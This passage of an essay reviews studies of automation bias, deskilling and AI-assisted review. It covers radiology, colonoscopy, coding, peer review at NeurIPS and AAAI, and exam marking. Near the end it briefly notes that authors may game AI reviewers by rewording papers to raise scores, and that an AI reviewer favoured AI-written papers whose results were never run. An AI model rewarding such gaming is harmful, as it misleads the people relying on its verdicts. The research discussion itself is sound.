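Radiology has the best experiments on how experience affects checking. Sánchez describes one that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

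Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Correct suggestions probably improved accuracy too, so the gap between each group's two figures overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions.

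A later study used real software and found specialists harder to mislead. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's marks and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

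Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less of experience in reading brain scans. Without the AI, they were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely marked spots. With the false marks, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. Qualified general radiologists went from 18 certain readings to 14, a difference that could have been chance. The three specialists in brain imaging were certain 19 times both with and without the marks.

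The software also helped the trainees, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Anyone deciding whether to give it to trainees would have to weigh the missed aneurysms it prevents against the unnecessary scans it causes.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues did not test what happens when the software overlooks an aneurysm. Many of their readers weren't worried about this because they assumed the manufacturer had set the software to miss very little. Taib's results make that confidence look risky. Specialists in the first study resisted false marks, while readers in Taib's study, with a median of 14 years' experience, missed unmarked cancers. Both studies are small, but the contrast makes sense because a false mark shows the specialist exactly where to look, and the specialist can see that the "aneurysm" is only a loop in the artery.

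A few years of training may be enough to help people resist some wrong advice from AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case described the findings in text and gave an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half the estimates were wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of the cases with a correct estimate, but in only 45.3% of those with a wrong one. Among trainees in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a period in breast radiology, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

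These older trainees seem to have done far better against wrong advice than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, which is odd if experience protects people. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret an image, and many images are ambiguous. In the text cases the findings were already in words, so anyone who understood the words could see that the estimate didn't fit. Experts may therefore be protected by their own reading of the evidence, which long experience makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. For an evaluator, the equivalent is knowing from the records that 200 people enrolled. Ines could not know from twenty years of evaluating other programmes that 60 people had dropped out of this one, although that experience might lead her to ask.

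A person checking a draft can also notice an error and still not correct it. The junior trainees trusted the wrong estimates less than the right ones, with median ratings of 3 and 4 out of 5, but still followed many of the wrong ones. When trainees at either level classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the next step that the estimate implied 19.4% of the time. In the aneurysm study, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's marks even when they doubted them, because they feared legal trouble.

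General training about AI does not seem to be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned significantly less well. The course may have helped a little, which the trial could not test because every doctor had taken it, but it did not stop the errors from affecting their reasoning.

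Telling people to be suspicious of machines may not help either. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under either label. A senior doctor who signs a junior's report, or a judge who signs a clerk's opinion, presumably faces a similar difficulty.

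These percentages are not reliable estimates of detection rates in a real workplace. The suggestions were often simulated, the researchers planted or selected the errors, and no patient would suffer if a reader got a case wrong. People may be more careful with real patients, and they may learn where a real tool tends to fail, which they can't do when researchers choose the errors. But about a third of the suggestions in Dratsch's main test were wrong, and errors that frequent ought to keep people alert. If rare errors make people less watchful, those who use a good tool every day could catch a smaller share of its errors than the participants did.

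But errors are sometimes at least as common outside the laboratory. Kim, Schramm and colleagues estimate that if 2% of people scanned have an aneurysm, only about one in nine of a typical AI system's marks would show a real one. A radiologist in ordinary practice would have to reject the other eight.

People and AI can still do better together than people alone. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, with no more false alarms. A system can achieve that even if its radiologists rarely catch what the AI misses, as long as the AI misses little. The figures do not show how many of the remaining cancers a radiologist would have found without the AI.

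## How evaluators lose skill or never gain it

In the radiology experiments, more experienced participants were generally better at resisting wrong suggestions from AI, probably because they could interpret the evidence themselves. They learned to do that mainly by working without AI. An evaluator who starts every job from an AI draft gets much less of that practice.

Suppose Ruth always opens the enrolment list first because of a mistake she made as a trainee. She left the dropouts out of a report, her supervisor wrote "Where are the other 40?" in the margin, and she had to redo the comparison. She had to make a judgement to write the report, and the comment showed her what was wrong with it. If an LLM had written the report and included the dropouts, Ruth would have handed in a better report, but she might still not know to look for them.

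Psychologists separate performance, which is how well people do a task while practising it, from learning, which is a lasting change that carries over to other conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies this distinction to AI. Practice that feels hard often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly, so an assistant that takes over the hard parts can improve the work while reducing the learning. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, goes further and argues that a competent AI draft is "worse than no draft at all" for learning.

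While the tool works well, the loss of skill is hard to see. Cline expects it to stay hidden until a lawyer has to work without AI or train somebody else. Suppose an LLM makes a serious error in 2% of its drafts, and an evaluator who used to catch 60% of those errors now catches 20%. In 1,000 reports, 16 errors get through instead of eight, and few employers would notice eight more. If the LLM then drafts reports on an unfamiliar kind of programme and makes serious errors in 10% of them, 80 errors per 1,000 reports get through instead of 40.

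### Lost skill, missing skill and less effort

An evaluator who does badly without AI may have lost an ability they once had, which is deskilling. A trainee may never have acquired the ability because a machine did the work during training, and some researchers call this never-skilling. Or the evaluator may still have the ability but try less hard because they are used to help.

To tell these apart, a researcher could ask evaluators to review the records of ten programmes with the AI switched off. Each programme's records would contain one important fact that is easy to overlook. The table shows invented results for how many of these facts the evaluators find.

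| | Before using AI | After a year with AI | The same week, with a bonus for each find | Similar people after a year without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Less effort | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Never-skilling | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The bonus helps distinguish people who can't find the facts from people who aren't trying. The comparison group matters most for trainees, whose rise from 2 to 3 would look like progress without the group that reached 7. Fan also recommends testing people again after a delay and on unfamiliar problems, because someone can do well on a test straight after practice and forget what they learned within a month. Most studies of AI and skill use only some of these methods.

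### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The main evidence that AI can deskill experienced professionals comes from endoscopists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They use a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas on the screen, but the doctors had it only on some days. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that in the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, according to Sánchez, and the true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

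This was an observational study, so the AI may not have caused the drop. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and those examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, which would have revealed other changes between the periods, such as a heavier workload.

Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time to forget something learned over 2,000 procedures. The researchers suggest that regular exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which sounds more like reduced effort than lost ability, though a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way.

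Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies as each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from the first period to the last.

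Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore wear off once doctors stop using the tool. That would be reassuring, but most evaluators who use AI drafts have no plans to stop, so they will resemble the Polish doctors.

There are also less reassuring explanations for these results. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. Their rate after the AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%, a range wide enough to include a fall almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first period and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies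 in the last period.

Skill may fade more over many years. In a 2018 study described in Scientific American, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and others looked at accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Evaluators have not used LLMs for long enough to show whether the same will happen to them.

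### Giving up sooner

A few minutes of AI help can be enough to make people do worse on their own. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, others worked alone, and then everyone did three more problems without AI. People could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

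In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. But this comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the people working alone and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weak participants remained in the AI group.

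In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The differences were larger in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. People who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

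This isn't deskilling, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The people working alone had had more practice, which probably explains part of the gap, and the skipping suggests that effort explains some of the rest. Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone begins to feel slow. They also suggest that people who rarely work alone don't find out what they can do.

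The participants had little reason to persist, because they got the same pay whatever they answered and lost the AI without warning. An evaluator who has to sign a report has more at stake. The researchers also tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have disappeared by the next morning.

People's results seem to have depended on what they asked the AI for. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

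### Learning less in the first place

Trainees have less skill to lose, but they risk not gaining it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software developers, most of them junior. The developers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest. That group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

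The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial, points out that the developers without AI made more errors while working. Fixing these errors themselves may be how they learned to recognise them. Ruth's weekend with the dropouts was similar.

Some of the developers with AI learned as much as those without. From screen recordings, the researchers identified 12 people who had relied on the AI to write or debug their code. These 12 averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another 12 had used the AI to understand what they were doing, by asking questions about concepts or requesting explanations along with the code. They averaged about 69%, slightly more than the developers without AI. Two people in this second group had let the AI write the code and then asked it follow-up questions. They averaged 86%, compared with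 39% for the four low scorers who had also let the AI write the code.

With groups this small, a single unusual developer could change the averages, and the better developers may have been the ones who asked questions. Because access to AI was assigned at random, the study shows that it lowered the average score, but not that asking questions prevents the loss. Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after the task and did not test whether the gap would last.

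*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Bastani and colleagues that varied the AI tool. Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot that would give them the answers, with a tutor that used the same model but gave hints, or without AI. Students with the chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower when they later took an exam on their own. If the students without AI had averaged 60 marks on the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

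The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools were teaching the students a great deal. The researchers assigned the tools at random, so this is better evidence than the developers' screen recordings that the kind of help matters. It doesn't show that hints are harmless for every task. GPT-4 is also an old model now, although a chatbot with better answers might give students even less reason to work out their own.

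Some losses last for weeks. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

### People who kept what they learned

People can also retain what they learn from AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the gains were largest for new and less skilled agents. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement. Less experienced agents had also started to communicate more like the best ones, which suggests they had learned from the assistant.

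Tsipursky thinks feedback may explain the difference between these agents and the mathematics students. An agent edits a suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and tries again with the next customer, whereas a student who copies a solution does no mathematics. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The evidence from the outages comes from one company and is weaker than evidence from a planned trial.

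*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students learned more with AI. The study gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. They scored 3.9 points higher a week later, though that difference was only marginally significant. The gains lasted for students who had asked the AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them, but only seven students fell clearly into the second group.

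Both groups in this experiment spent about the same time learning. The students with AI wrote less and spent more of the session reading and looking for information. Evaluators usually delegate to save time, and a reviewer who saves an hour on a review is unlikely to spend it rereading the paper. Contractor and Reyes accept that in ordinary work the effect of AI on learning depends on what people do with the time they save.

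Legal work is closer to evaluation, since lawyers have to weigh sources and give reasons. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students. Some used AI to summarise and combine legal sources, which improved that work by 50% to 70%. All of the students then analysed a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier did better. They may have become better at legal reasoning, or they may only have understood those sources better when they started the analysis. Finally, everyone used AI to revise their memos. The weaker memos often improved, while some of the stronger ones got worse.

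The study that comes closest to testing evaluators' own judgement is a 2026 trial with patent lawyers by the economist David Autor and colleagues. The trial plan, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, has the lawyers draft parts of a patent and then criticise and correct two drafts by other people. They do this twice, three months apart, and some use an AI tool in their daily work in between. Experts rate the results without knowing which lawyers had AI. Contractor and Reyes report that AI improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Their result covers unaided work as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the senior lawyers got better at criticising drafts or only at writing them.

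Nobody seems to have tested whether peer reviewers, examiners or programme evaluators judge less well after a year of working from AI drafts. The colonoscopy studies involve doctors, who do judge evidence, but measure only whether they notice something, not how they weigh it. Participants in the other studies were mostly learning a new subject or practising a skill with clear right answers. Evaluators seldom find out whether a verdict was right. For example, a reviewer who wrongly rejects a paper may never hear of it again. Much of their feedback therefore comes from supervisors, co-reviewers and the people they evaluate. If those people are responding to the LLM's reasons rather than the evaluator's own, the evaluator learns less from their comments.

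### Epistemic de-skilling

Managers have a similar problem, because they also make judgements that no answer key can confirm. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (September 2026) summarises an article by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues in the *Academy of Management Review* about practical wisdom, which managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people. The researchers use "epistemic de-skilling" to mean the gradual loss of knowledge-related abilities when people hand too much of their thinking to generative AI. They say managers lose the ability to do particular tasks, and also the habit of asking important questions and looking for other points of view.

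They expect this mostly when managers are short of time and use AI as a shortcut. They also describe the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers use AI to challenge their assumptions and test their reasoning. Up-skilling takes more effort, and they expect it mainly where managers know they will have to justify their decisions.

The article proposes a theoretical model of how managers might lose or gain judgement, but it doesn't measure whether they do. The model is still useful for thinking about evaluators because it includes conditions that an employer can change. When the consultancy gives Ines 12 drafts a day, she has very little time, but she also has to answer for every report she signs. Someone would have to study people in her position to find out whether the time pressure outweighs the accountability.

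One part of the model seems doubtful for current LLMs. Lindebaum argues that AI systems often struggle to explain their answers, and that people think harder when they have to fill the gaps themselves. But an LLM that leaves out the dropouts can still fluently explain why 62% against 55% shows that the programme is effective. Ines would see no gap in that explanation unless she already knew that people were missing from the figures.

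### Which skills are worth keeping

People have often given up skills without much regret. Satellite navigation has made drivers worse at finding their way, and most of them presumably think it was worth it. If an LLM is always available and does a task better than Ruth, then a test of how well she does it alone measures a skill that no funder is paying for. She could stop dividing 87 by 140 by hand, and perhaps stop writing smooth paragraphs, without making her reports any worse.

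People usually reply that evaluators need the skill to supervise the tool. The developers with AI had learned least about finding errors, which is the skill they would need most when checking AI-written code. Anthropic expects some skills, such as remembering the exact form of a command, to matter less as AI writes more of the code, but understanding what the code does and why it fails will still matter. For an evaluator, knowing how to phrase a finding is like remembering a command, and asking what happened to the other 60 people is like finding the error.

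Supervising may not require being able to do the work. Film critics don't direct films, and a good editor may be a poor novelist. People could perhaps learn to check drafts just by checking them, but only if they found out what they had missed. In ordinary work nobody tells them, because an error that gets past the checker usually goes unnoticed. When Ruth wrote her own reports, her supervisor could see her mistakes in them. If Karl signs an LLM's draft, a supervisor who finds a mistake learns something about the LLM but not much about what Karl would have done.

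The need for supervision also doesn't justify preserving every skill. Keeping a skill takes time, through training or scheduled work without AI, and the tool may rarely fail in a way that only a person could catch. A reasonable test is whether the evaluator would need the skill to discover that a draft is wrong. Evaluators can check division with a calculator, and any reader can see that a paragraph is clumsy. But they need to know how to decide whom to count to discover that a comparison should include the dropouts.

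An experienced evaluator may need only occasional practice to keep that ability, while a trainee still has to acquire it. An employer could therefore give AI drafts to senior staff and have trainees write their own, and the result for patent lawyers gives this some support. But in the Norwegian trial, only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and they showed no clear loss afterwards. If their hospitals had withheld the AI to protect their training, these doctors would probably have missed polyps in some of their patients.

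## When more human judgement makes an evaluation worse

The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found more polyps with AI than without it, so relying on their own judgement alone seems to have made their evaluations worse. Most people who worry about AI drafts assume the opposite, that an evaluation improves when a person does more of the judging. Peer reviewers, examiners and programme evaluators can't assume they are different from those doctors. If they judge badly, keeping AI from influencing their judgement also leaves their mistakes in place.

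### Two committees, one paper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how inconsistent its reviewers are by having two committees judge the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment. In 2021 the organisers duplicated a tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, without telling any of them. The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 (23%) of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out.

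That is worse than it sounds, because the committees accepted only 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees that each accept a share *a* of the papers at random will disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, which here is 35.1%, so the real committees were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The first experiment, in 2014, was smaller but gave almost the same result, with disagreements on 43 of 166 papers. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), some people were surprised by how inconsistent the committees were, although guesses made beforehand had been roughly right.

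Some of this disagreement is harmless, because many papers could reasonably go either way. The 2021 figure falls to 16% without the cases that an area chair had marked as close. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite decisions. If every paper has a right decision, one committee was wrong each time the two disagreed, so at least 11.5% of all their decisions were mistakes. The true share would be higher, because both committees can also make the same mistake.

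For that reason these experiments can't detect a prejudice that most reviewers share. In the comments on Times Higher Education's *Could generative AI improve the REF?* (2025), a debate about the UK's national assessment of university research, one reader points out that people with foreign-sounding names often face disadvantages in publishing. The reader concludes that the risk of biased AI is not a blanket argument against using it. Tiredness probably adds to the problem, because an examiner reads the eightieth script of the day less well than the eighth, and candidates can't choose their place in the order.

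Current LLMs seem to agree with human reviewers about as well as one committee agrees with another. The average scores from the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.59. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had several LLMs review 100 ICLR submissions and compared their scores with the human ones. The correlation was 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because half of the papers were rejected ones with low scores and half were accepted ones with high scores, and reviewers agree more easily about those than about papers in the middle. Still, an author might wonder how much a hurried human reviewer adds.

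### Overriding a better judge

Keeping a person in charge of an AI usually doesn't combine the strengths of both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most people had used an LLM. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

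The result depended on which of them was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
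|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, and that people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one don't.

With only two possible answers, an override either corrects the machine or spoils a right answer. In the hotel task, people must have spoiled four more answers per hundred than they corrected. An override therefore helps on average only if it is right more than half the time, which gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose an LLM reaches the right verdict on 90 programmes out of 100, and Ines suspects that one of its verdicts is wrong. Before she checks, the odds are nine to one that the LLM is right. To justify overriding it, she needs evidence more than nine times as likely to appear when the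 LLM is wrong as when it is right. If the LLM is right 98% of the time, the evidence must be more than 49 times as likely. Finding sixty people missing from a comparison would easily be enough, but a feeling that the programme was a bit disappointing would not. If she overrides a dozen of the 100 verdicts on such feelings and is right about five, accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

LLMs have not changed the general pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The three researchers delegated most of the work to AI agents, which found the papers, screened them and extracted the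 numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, and they warn that the agents may have misread some experiments.

The shortfall is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and experimenters may have tested it alone mainly where they expected it to do well. Choosing the winner after seeing the results also slightly overstates the winner's performance, whereas an employer has to choose in advance. Finally, the experiments needed a numerical measure of performance, which someone judging whether a paper is important seldom has.

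Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole. The researchers did not vary this, so other features of the experiments may explain the difference. But it suggests that the usual arrangement, in which a person reconsiders a machine's verdict, may be among the worst ways to use either. When an evaluator is less accurate than the machine and can't tell when it is wrong, the results support leaving the machine's verdict unchanged.

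### An AI review for every paper

The largest trial of AI reviewing so far took place at AAAI-26, another big AI conference, in late 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one review labelled as AI-written. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised its own review and revised it. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar each.

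The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and the conference used as many human reviewers as it would have without AI. Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review, human or AI, and the organisers received 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated the AI reviews worse on the other three criteria: overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

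These answers show what people thought of the reviews, not how good the reviews were. Respondents chose whether to take part, and different people answered about the human and AI reviews. Authors supplied 2,500 of the 3,825 responses about human reviews but only 575 of the 2,009 about AI reviews. Authors may well resent a human reviewer who gave their paper a low score, whereas the AI reviews gave no scores. Consistent with this, the preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members than among authors.

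Biswas and colleagues also built a benchmark to test whether the AAAI system finds real flaws. An LLM planted 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one per copy, and another model judged whether each review mentioned the error. The AAAI system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for an LLM simply told to review the paper. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about the work's significance (45%).

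The benchmark compares two ways of using an LLM. No human reviewer read the altered papers, so we don't know what share of the errors people would have caught. The benchmark also doesn't count the false criticisms that came with the true ones. Neither the survey nor the benchmark measured whether the conference accepted better papers. Among the committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and 55.6% said it had not.

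The trial is good evidence that AI reviews have some value. Nearly half of the committee members thought the AI had raised concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to find. Slightly more, 49.4%, thought it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These results support using both kinds of review, but we can infer little from them about what would happen if the conference dismissed its human reviewers.

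### Where people disagree about what is good

In the written comments on the AAAI reviews, the most common complaint was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking LLMs which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models scored within the margin of error of guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models, but even the best fell well short of the researchers' figure.

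The human figure of 77% needs as much care as the machine's. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, scored 135 proposals that an LLM had written. At first, their preferences between proposals matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Among judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion, agreement rose to 68%. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs in which that researcher had also scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

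So the human advantage holds for pairs where a researcher saw a clear difference and was still confident after talking it over. A single researcher choosing between two proposals might do no better than the LLM. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

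The test also treats the researchers' opinion as the right answer. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results, and a model with better judgement than the researchers would have lost marks for disagreeing with them. But some of the models' mistakes were more than differences of opinion. Changing the order of two proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions.

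Other tests suggest that the weakness is in choosing research questions rather than in research judgement as a whole. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite broader analyses that put AI's "experimental research taste" above that of human experts. In their own test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a study well is difficult, but an expert can write down standards for it much more easily than they can write down what makes a question worth asking.

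People also have trouble identifying the best papers. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewed some of the same papers. One picked 29 of them for special presentation and the other picked 25, with three in common. If some papers really are outstanding, the committees were little better than a lottery at finding them. But researchers may simply value different things, in which case there may be no correct choice of best papers for a committee or a machine to make.

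### The same reader everywhere

One advantage of human inconsistency is that a rejected author can try again. If a good paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each of three conferences whose reviewers judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 87.5%. If all three instead use the same AI system, which recognises 70% of good papers and always gives a paper the same verdict, the system is more accurate than any of the committees, but all three conferences reject 30% of good papers, up from 12.5%.

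Inconsistent reviewers also let in more bad papers, for the same reason. A bad paper with a 15% chance at each of three conferences has a 39% chance of getting into at least one. A machine that wrongly accepts 10% of bad papers accepts the same 10% at every conference. Inconsistency is therefore worth accepting only if overlooking good ideas harms a field more than publishing bad papers does. The case for inconsistency seems clearer in hiring, because an applicant whom every employer's software rejects for the same bad reason has nowhere else to apply.

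Li and colleagues simulated something like this. They took 100 papers by people and had an AI system write others on the same topics. GPT-5.5 then reviewed all of them, and the system revised and resubmitted the rejected papers for up to six rounds. The AI reviewer gave higher scores to the AI-written papers. Human reviewers did not share this preference, which is to their credit, because the AI system had only predicted its experimental results, without running the experiments. Papers by people on subjects such as risk and fairness still got low scores after several revisions, although the human reviewers considered them valuable.

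A single reader is also easier to game. An author can't test a draft on three unknown reviewers, but can keep running it through an LLM until the score goes up. In the simulation, AI polishing was associated with higher scores from the AI reviewer. Li and colleagues also cite Baumann and others (2026), who warn that automated reviewers may agree with one another too much and may be open to "paper laundering", in which rewording raises a paper's score without changing the science. An AI reviewer's accuracy on last year's papers may therefore overstate its accuracy once authors know it will review theirs. Good prose sways human reviewers too, but what sways them varies from one reviewer to another.

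### If the machine is more accurate

In the Times Higher Education debate, the literature professor James Loxley writes that grading research relies on "ineliminably human judgement". He adds that handing over any of it would place too much trust in a technology that is not intelligent. The worry about trust concerns results, so it would disappear if the technology turned out to grade well, but the claim that the judgement has to be human might remain.

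Some reasons for keeping human judgement are instrumental, meaning they depend on it improving the result. Other reasons are that people are owed a human judgement or that it is valuable in itself, and these don't depend on better results. People who defend human evaluators often give both kinds of reason at once, and only a case in which the machine does better can separate them. Suppose an exam board with 10,000 candidates has senior examiners re-mark a sample without time pressure. It finds that its ordinary markers give 8% of candidates the wrong grade and an LLM gives 3% the wrong grade.

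On these figures, markers would make more mistakes than they caught, so the board can't rely on the most common instrumental arguments for human marking, that markers understand the subject better or catch the machine's mistakes. Instrumental arguments about the whole system are stronger. Candidates may learn to write for the machine, so the 3% figure may not last, and noticing when it stops being true takes examiners who still know how to mark. These are reasons to keep some examiners in practice and have them mark a sample, but not to have a person mark all 10,000 scripts.

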